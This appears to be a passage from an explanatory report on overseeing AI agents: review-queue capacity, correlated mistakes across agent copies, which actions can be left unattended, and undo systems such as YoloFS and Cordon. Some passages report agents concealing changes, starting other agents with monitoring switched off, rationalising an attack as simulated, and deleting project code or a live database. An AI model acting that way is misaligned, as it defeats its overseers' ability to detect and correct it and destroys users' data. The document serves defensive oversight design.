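The queue grows because reviewers can't save up their free time. If they run out of flags on a quiet Monday and sit idle for an hour, they can't use that hour when twelve flags arrive on Tuesday. Flags take five times as long with a team working at 98% of its capacity as with one at 90%, though a manager may consider the busier team efficient. For the same reason, a small increase in capacity helps a great deal when the team is near its limit. At 49 flags a week, going from 50 reviews to 55 cuts the mean time from seven days to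 1.2. Removing five false alarms a week would have a similar effect.

AI agents may already be slowing the review of software security warnings. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) examines how long published warnings about software flaws wait for review before they enter GitHub's reviewed database. The median wait was 7.4 days where the fix showed signs of an AI agent's involvement and 6.0 days for other warnings from the same months. Among warnings that first appeared in a US government database, the medians were 12.0 days with signs of an agent and 7.4 days without. Waits also grew during 2026. One possible reason is that agents make it easy to submit changes, while people still have to check each one. But the waiting times of the two groups overlap a lot, and the flaws that people fix with agents may differ from the rest, so the comparison doesn't prove that agents caused the delay.

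A serious incident can fill the review queue all at once. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that produces 5,000 flags for reviewers who can process 50 a week. Clearing them would take almost two years, even if no other flags arrived. If the usual 45 a week kept coming, reviewers could clear only five flags a week from the backlog, which would take about 19 years. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments could treat a sudden increase in review times as an alarm.

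Pistillo and colleagues' estimate of two years is probably too pessimistic for Anthropic. It uses Anthropic's figure of 50 a week, which, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, is the number that an automatic filter passes to reviewers. The reviewers might be able to read many more, and Pistillo and colleagues expect reviewers to speed up in an emergency. At 500 a week, they would finish in ten weeks, which is still far too long if the agents continue to act in the meantime.

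The company doesn't have to read every flag before it responds. If a normal week brings 45 flags, it would get more than 70 by chance less than once in a thousand weeks, so a count that high is alone a good reason to pause the agents. A random sample is then enough to find out what is going on. If reviewers read 60 flags, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of any problem that accounts for 5% of the total. That takes little more than a week at the normal pace, and they can then use a program to sort the remaining flags by type.

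A single difficult case can also delay all other reviews if a company gives it to the team that handles daily flags. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, reviewed the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that they worked through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages, that they spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, and that the AI models they used for the analysis cost about $400,000.

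### Copies that make the same mistake

These calculations treat mistakes as separate events, but copies of one agent are likely to make the same mistakes.

Review can catch a mistake sooner when many copies of an agent make the same one. Suppose a hundred copies each handle one contract a day and a reviewer reads five of the contracts. If only one copy makes a mistake, there is a 5% chance that its contract is among the five. If all hundred misread the same clause, every contract in the sample contains the mistake, and a reviewer with a 50% chance of noticing it in each one has a 97% chance of catching it on the first day.

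But the time to harm also gets shorter. If each misread contract costs $50 a day and the company accepts a loss of $10,000, one contract reaches that limit in 200 days and a hundred reach it in two. And if the reviewer also misunderstands the clause, they are no more likely to catch the mistake after reading five copies of it than after reading one.

The risk is greatest when the reviewer is a model of the same kind. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* shows that Claude models monitor the work of other Claude models, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee. A monitor that misreads the clause in the same way as the agent will pass all hundred contracts. It is unclear how often this happens. Checking work is a different task from producing it, so the monitor may notice things the agent overlooked. Planted mistakes would help here too,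 if the company takes them from its agents' real mistakes and compares how many each monitor catches.

A reviewer who uses a separate source of information avoids part of the problem. An accountant who compares the books with the bank statement will find a double payment even if every model involved labels it correct. For contracts, the company could have a lawyer read each new type of clause once, before a hundred copies of the model interpret it.

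### Agents that hide their mistakes

*q* depends on the reviewer and the kind of mistake, and also on the agent if it conceals what it has done. Suppose the reviewer catches half of the ordinary mistakes at each daily review but only 5% of the concealed ones. The mean time to detect is then 1.5 days for ordinary mistakes and 19.5 days for concealed ones. A more capable agent might reduce the 5% further, so a value of *q* that the company measured last year, or with mistakes that its own staff planted, could be far too high.

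The timing of reviews would also matter if an agent concealed what it did. Suppose an agent changes a security setting for two hours and then restores it. A reviewer who inspects the settings at nine every morning will miss the change if it happens in the afternoon. A daily inspection at a random time has a one in twelve chance of catching it. A record of every change, kept where the agent can't edit it, would always show it.

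Concealment doesn't seem to explain why the incidents above took so long to detect. Anthropic found its cases by reading its own transcripts months after the models had written them. In one case, according to the Office of Rep. Casar, the model noted that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that they were simulated. Anyone who had read that transcript in April would have had good reason to stop the run. Reading more transcripts sooner would have helped catch mistakes like this, and the formulas for ordinary mistakes apply to them.

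That evidence is one-sided, though, because a search of transcripts finds only what the transcripts contain. For this reason, the congressman's office had asked Anthropic about other kinds of evidence. Agents may also be able to escape monitoring altogether. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have started other agents with the monitoring switched off, and that Anthropic acknowledges "simple ways to disable monitoring" in its own systems. Monitoring can also fail without any action by an agent. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting at Anthropic stopped flags from reaching any reviewer.

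When the logs may be incomplete, the reviewer can check them against a record the agent doesn't control, such as the computing bill. If the bill shows 1,000 hours of agent work in a week and the logs cover only 940, someone has to explain the other 60. The comparison can reveal at the next weekly review a gap that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for months, though it doesn't show what happened during those hours.

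## Which tasks can be left unattended?

An owner who leaves an agent unattended relies on later review, automatic checks and the limits of the agent's permissions. Whether these are enough depends on the worst thing the agent could do before somebody reviews its work, so the owner has to consider each action it could take.

### A procedure for each action

Suppose an online shop's agent answers customers day and night, and a supervisor reviews its work at 9 a.m. every weekday. The supervisor can decide in six steps what the agent may do alone.

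1. List the harmful actions that the agent's permissions allow. *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions the foundational task for its provider, and lists typical actions for common kinds of agent. A customer service agent, for example, looks up past orders, writes replies, changes orders and processes refunds.
2. Estimate the shortest time to harm for each action, assuming that the mistake happens at the worst likely moment.
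3. Add up detection and response in a slow case. A mistake made just after Friday's review waits 72 hours for Monday's, although the average wait over the week is only about 22 hours. With four hours for the review and the repair, the slow case is 76 hours.
4. Allow a margin, because the estimates may be wrong. With a margin of half, weekday review is suitable only for mistakes that take at least 114 hours to do harm, or nearly five days.
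5. Check the miss rate, since a fast review doesn't help if the reviewer overlooks the mistake.
6. Choose the cheapest oversight that is fast enough and reliable enough for each action. If there is none, check the action first, remove the permission or make the action reversible.

The third and fourth steps replace the original condition with a stricter one:

1.5 × (slow detection + slow response) < shortest time to harm

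The supervisor might reach these results:

| Action | Shortest time to harm | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Move a closed complaint to the trash | 30 days, when the software erases it | Weekday review |
| Change a delivery address | 3 hours, the shop's waiting time before packing | Hourly review in the warehouse |
| Refund a customer | Seconds | Approval above a spending limit |
| Send a reply | Seconds | Approval, or a delay before sending |

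Hourly review is fast enough for addresses. A clerk sees the change within an hour and corrects it in half an hour, which comes to two and a quarter hours with the margin. But if the agent enters 20 wrong addresses a month and the clerk overlooks one in ten, two parcels a month will still go to the wrong address. A sock shop could accept that, but a pharmacy would need a better check, such as a program that compares the new address with the customer's message.

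The margin of half is arbitrary, and an owner with little experience with an agent should use a larger one. No margin protects against an action missing from the list, such as the deletion that PocketOS's founder didn't know his token allowed.

### The fastest harmful action

Whether a task can be left unattended depends on how quickly the agent could do harm with the actions it is permitted to take. The supervisor may expect the agent to spend the night filing complaints, but if it can also issue refunds, a mistake can cost money within seconds.

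To judge whether an agent's actions can be undone, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores a sequence of actions by its least reversible step, so one irreversible step brings the whole score to zero. Waghmare and Sufi use a similar rule, classifying an action by its most serious effect.

The rule covers every action the agent is permitted to take, because the agent may do something its owner doesn't expect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. One user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Another agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home folder, because "~" is also shorthand for that folder. Of the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project.

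An agent that can run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, can do almost anything its user's account can, so its permissions are hard to list. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, puts shell commands in the same tier as irreversible actions and has every one reviewed by default. Even a routine command can have hidden effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an ordinary build command that runs a malicious add-on, which then reads the user's secret key.

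Actions that are harmless on their own can also be harmful in combination. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) describes an agent that investigates a service failure. It reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it and sends the summary to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but together they may disclose the key. An owner who lists actions separately should also consider what the agent can read before it sends anything.

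One dangerous permission doesn't mean that somebody has to watch the whole task. The rule shows which permission to restrict first. If the shop's agent can't send replies or issue refunds by itself, its shortest time to harm rises from seconds to three hours. If it can't change addresses either, that rises to 30 days. (For damage that depends on a rare need, such as a broken backup, the rule is too strict, and the failure-finding interval is a better guide.)

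### Recovery windows and common tasks

How long an owner has to undo a deletion depends on the service, and sometimes on how the agent deletes the data. Railway used to give customers 48 hours to recover a storage volume deleted on its website, but deletions through its API, the interface for programs, were immediate and permanent. In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explains this to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April 2026, eleven days before an agent deleted PocketOS's database through the API. After the PocketOS case, Railway (2026) extended the 48 hours to API deletions.

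Other services have different rules. Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that customers cannot undo the deletion of a volume. Roboflow, which hosts tools for training image-recognition models, keeps deleted items in a trash folder for 30 days, according to its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*. Customers can also empty the trash immediately, so an agent with that permission could permanently delete items before the 30 days end.

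Even a 48-hour recovery window can be too short. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 5 p.m. on a Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, the window will have closed 16 hours earlier.

The table applies the procedure to common tasks. The times for named services come from their published rules, and all the others are estimates.

| Task | Likely time to harm | Review that would be in time | Can the agent do it unattended? |
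|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search | Days, until somebody relies on the result | Before anyone cites it | Yes, if it can't read anything confidential |
| Drafting | Hours or days, until somebody uses the draft | Before the draft goes out | Yes, if it can't send or publish |
| Code on a separate branch | Days, until somebody merges it | Before the merge | Yes, if only a person can merge |
| Tests in an isolated environment | No harm expected outside it | After the run | Yes, without live data, credentials or open network access |
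| Data cleaning | Days, until the cleaned copy replaces the original; 30 days for a deleted dataset version at Roboflow | Before the replacement | Yes, on a copy |
| Sending email | Seconds | None after sending | Only if something holds the email for review |
| Refunds and payments | Seconds to days, depending on the payment | Before the money leaves | Only within a limit per payment and per day |
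| Publishing | Minutes | None for confidential material | No, but it can prepare the page |
| Changing access rights | Seconds, if the wrong person is waiting | None | No, but it can propose the change |
| Deleting live data | Minutes for users; permanent loss of a volume after 48 hours at Railway, at once at Akamai | None for data in use | No |
| Migrating live data | Minutes after the switch to the new system | Before the switch | Only the copying, with the original untouched |

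Literature search has a condition even though the agent only reads, because a web address can carry text to the site's owner. An agent that has read a confidential file could disclose part of it while looking something up. Waghmare and Sufi's rule therefore treats an action that could send information out as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list.

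Code on a separate branch is safe only if saving it doesn't trigger anything else. Some companies automatically publish a preview of each branch, so an agent that writes a customer's name into the code might disclose it within minutes.

Being able to ask for the money back isn't enough to make refunds safe to leave unattended, because a customer who receives $4,000 by mistake may have already spent it. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a refund or delete function doesn't by itself show that the consequences are limited.

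### A coding agent left overnight

Suppose a developer asks an agent to replace an outdated software library in a shop's website. The agent starts at ten in the evening, and the developer returns at eight the next morning.

In the first arrangement, the agent has no live credentials. It works in an isolated environment on a copy of the code with invented customers, and can save its changes only to its own branch. At five past ten it misunderstands how the new library rounds prices. It then builds the rest of the night's work on that mistake. The developer finds the error at ten the next morning, after two hours of review, and throws the work away. The mistake went unnoticed for almost twelve hours, but no customer saw a wrong price, because only the developer can merge the branch. The shop has lost a night and perhaps $40 in computing costs. (A spending cap prevents an agent that gets stuck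 from running up a much larger bill.)

The second arrangement is the same except that a file in the project contains a key to the live database, so a mistaken command could delete the data. If the shop can tolerate five minutes without its database, the developer will arrive hours too late. An automatic alarm would help, but if it takes 2 minutes, the engineer on call needs 15 to get to a keyboard and the restoration takes 30, the shop is still without its database for 47 minutes.

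| | Without live credentials | With live credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest harmful action | Spoiling code on its own branch | Deleting the live database |
| Time to harm | Until the developer merges the code | 5 minutes |
| Detection and response | About 12 hours | 47 minutes with an alarm |
| Leave it overnight? | Yes | No |

The agent is equally skilled with or without the database key, and it will probably never touch the database. But if it deletes the data on one night in 2,000 and the loss costs $100,000, the key adds an expected $50 a night to the cost of a task that doesn't need it.

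*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) similarly distinguishes three levels of permission for coding agents: reading only, editing inside an isolated workspace, and full access, which includes credentials and destructive commands. It recommends requiring human approval for actions at the third level.

The owner also has to make sure that the isolation holds. Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents. Three of them isolated shell commands only if the user turned isolation on, two could rerun a failed command outside the isolated environment, and one had no isolation. Network access matters too. According to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), OpenAI's agent Codex disables the network by default, while Claude Code's isolated environment allows connections only to approved sites.

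If the job requires a change to the live database, the agent can write the change overnight and test it on a copy. The developer can then run it on the live database in the morning, with a fresh backup ready.

### Making more tasks safe to leave

An owner can make a task safer to leave unattended by delaying its effects or by detecting mistakes sooner. A delay adds to the time to harm, but it helps only if a person or program checks the work before the delay ends. Suppose the shop's agent writes 40 emails overnight and the software holds them until 10 a.m. The supervisor reads them at 9 and stops the two addressed to the wrong customers. Holding each email for only ten minutes would not help overnight unless a program compared the recipients with the orders in that time.

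If nobody needs the data immediately, recoverable deletion and separate backups also add time before a deletion causes harm, provided the agent can't empty the trash or reach the backups.

A staged release limits how many people a mistake affects. If the shop has 10,000 customers and first shows a new checkout page to 1% of them, a fault that stops every purchase affects 100 people instead of 10,000. But a small first stage can miss a rarer fault. If a fault affects one customer in 500, the chance that at least one of the 100 encounters it is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18%. With a second stage of 10%, or 1,000 customers, the chance is 86%, so that stage is worthwhile even if the first goes well.

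A spending limit makes damage build up gradually instead of all at once. When detection is slow, a mistake that starts on Friday morning continues until Monday afternoon, so the agent can use up four daily limits. If the shop accepts a loss of at most $1,000, it can let the agent refund up to $250 a day. The supervisor's weekday review then catches the mistake before the loss exceeds $1,000, even though each refund takes effect within seconds. Keeping the margin of half as well would require a lower limit of about $167 a day.

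Automatic tests after each change can shorten the time to detect a mistake from a morning to a few minutes. Hourly reconciliation, which compares the agent's payments with the bank's records, also speeds up the detection of payment mistakes. Both methods detect only the kinds of mistakes that somebody has thought to check for.

A checkpoint can let the owner find a mistake before leaving. Suppose an agent has to copy 50,000 customer records at two a second, which takes about seven hours. The owner has it stop after 500 records, or a little over four minutes, and compares some of the copies with the originals. If phone numbers are in the postcode field, only 500 records need correcting. The first batch should be chosen at random, because the oldest 500 customers may all have domestic addresses, and the agent may make mistakes only with foreign ones.

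### Research on undoing an agent's work

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEX* for letting an agent act and checking the result afterwards. They argue that people often find it easier to judge what an action did than to judge a piece of code beforehand. To make this safe, their software lets users undo actions and, where that is impossible, limits the possible damage.

For a database, the software can hold a change open until the user confirms it, or it can ask a language model to write a reverse command and test that command on a small artificial database. It saves earlier versions of files. For messages and other online services, it looks up or generates an action that reverses the original. It also gives the agent credentials only for the services that the user's request mentions, so a request to send a message wouldn't give the agent access to the bank. Patil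 and colleagues describe the design but report no measurements of how often undo worked. They also concede that checking the result isn't always best. For an audit report, for example, it may be better to check how the auditor reached the conclusions.

Later systems plan for recovery in more detail. SagaLLM (Kang et al., 2025) prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. Stratus, which repairs faults in online services, keeps a list of its actions so that a separate agent can undo them. In the tests in *SREGym* (2026), Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate at repairing faults, which the paper attributes to undoing failed attempts and trying again. With a weaker model, Stratus had the lowest success rates, so undoing actions didn't make up for poor decisions.

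Other systems keep changes provisional until somebody accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which stores an agent's file changes separately and shows the agent what each command did. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly caused damage, such as a formatting script that deleted documentation. Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of them. In the other 3 it accepted the damage as normal, but the user could still reject the changes. Without YoloFS, Claude Code did the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks. Unexpected changes were easy to spot because the projects had at most 41 lines of code, and the agent would probably miss more of them in a large project.

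YoloFS also needed fewer responses from the user. On 112 routine tasks, it averaged 0.4 per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and almost all the tasks succeeded either way.

Chen and colleagues extend this to messages and other outside effects. Their system, Cordon, makes local changes in a hidden copy and holds outgoing actions in an outbox. It checks the whole chain of steps before releasing anything, so it can detect, for example, that a summary came from a log containing a secret key. In 45 risky test tasks, Cordon stopped every harmful effect before it became final. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 too late. Chen and colleagues designed the tests around risks that spread over several steps, which is what Cordon looks for, so the perfect score doesn't predict its miss rate in ordinary work. Their speed measurements also leave out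 time spent waiting for approvals.

*Shall We Approve?* applies the same principle to single commands. Its system runs a command in an isolated environment, records the effects, and then decides whether to keep the result. If it rejects the command, it restores the earlier state.

Blocking every irreversible action may also stop an agent from doing useful work. Kang and colleagues' program refuses an action if it can't find a good enough way to undo it. They tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, with the largest gains for weaker models on the airline tasks. Scores for the shop often fell, in one case from 0.46 to 0.21. The scores measure completed tasks and don't show how much harm the program prevented.

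*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found an undo function in only 27 of 435 works. Functions that could undo outside effects, such as payments, were even rarer.

### What undo cannot restore

Undoing an agent's actions can't make somebody forget what they have read. An owner can delete a leaked password from a web page and replace it with a new one, but a patient can't replace the facts in a leaked medical record. YoloFS therefore asks for permission before an agent reads a sensitive file, though it lets the agent change other files freely. Cordon can hold a message back, but once it has released the message, it can only record what happened and help with the consequences.

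An undo command can also fail when other people have continued working. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent save a change to a shared code history, and then a colleague saved another. The usual undo command removed the colleague's change from the history and left the agent's in place. A version that first checked for later changes stopped without undoing anything, which preserved the colleague's work but left a person to fix the agent's mistake.

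Whether undo works may depend on small details, such as the browser or the kind of text field. In another of their tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored text from an editor with formatting. An owner who relies on undo should test it on the software the agent will use.

Restoring the environment can also leave the agent's own information out of date. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always restore an agent's context, the text it works from, to an earlier state, but can only partly restore the outside world. If the owner restores a database while the agent still believes the deleted records are gone, the agent may create duplicates. *AgentRewind* (2026) addresses this by restoring the context and the environment together, while keeping a note of what went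 wrong so that the agent doesn't repeat it.

People may also become less careful when they know they can undo a mistake. The tests of YoloFS and Cordon can't show how often this happens, because programs or fixed rules made the decisions that users would normally make. Suppose a company switches from daily to weekly reviews of deletions because its host now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. Daily reviews would have found every mistaken deletion in time to recover the data, but weekly reviews will find only two in seven in time if nothing else reveals them.

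Real users don't always notice file damage in time, even without a false sense of security. In the public incident reports collected by Zhong and colleagues that included this information, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The damage was permanent in 40% of the cases with known outcomes. As with other collections of public incidents, these percentages probably don't apply to ordinary mistakes.

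### Published advice on reversibility

Partnership on AI's advice to base controls on stakes and reversibility is a sensible starting point, but it counts deletion as irreversible. A deletion on Roboflow can be undone for 30 days, while one on Akamai causes immediate loss, so the two can require different oversight.

Waghmare and Sufi give more specific advice, with a default for each of five classes:

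| Can the action be undone? | Default |
|---|---|
| It changes nothing | Act alone |
| Yes, exactly | Act, then notify somebody |
| Another action makes up for it at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Only with outside help or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| No | Never act alone |

The approved budget corresponds to the spending limit on refunds. Changes to access rights belong in the fourth class, consistent with the table of tasks.

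Actions are hard to sort into these classes. Tool makers provide hints about whether a tool is read-only or destructive, but for 118 of 481 tools, these hints led to a different class than Waghmare and Sufi's own draft labels. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, only 75 stayed the same, and most of the others moved to a more cautious class. An owner should therefore check what a tool does before relying on its label.

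Reversibility also doesn't measure severity. *L3M* uses its tiers to decide where to focus review, and warns that an operation's tier doesn't mean it is harmless. An agent could switch off a hospital's alarm system and switch it back on an hour later, but a patient who needed help in that hour may already have been harmed.

The defaults also leave out how soon somebody will respond. "Act, then notify" works only if a person reads the notification and undoes the action while recovery is still possible. Waghmare and Sufi's records have an optional field for how long undo remains possible, but the default depends only on the class. A company could record beside that figure how long it takes to detect and respond to a problem in a slow case. For a volume at Railway, the figures would be 48 hours for recovery and 76 hours for detection and response, so the company would know it needs somebody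 to check for deletions at the weekend.
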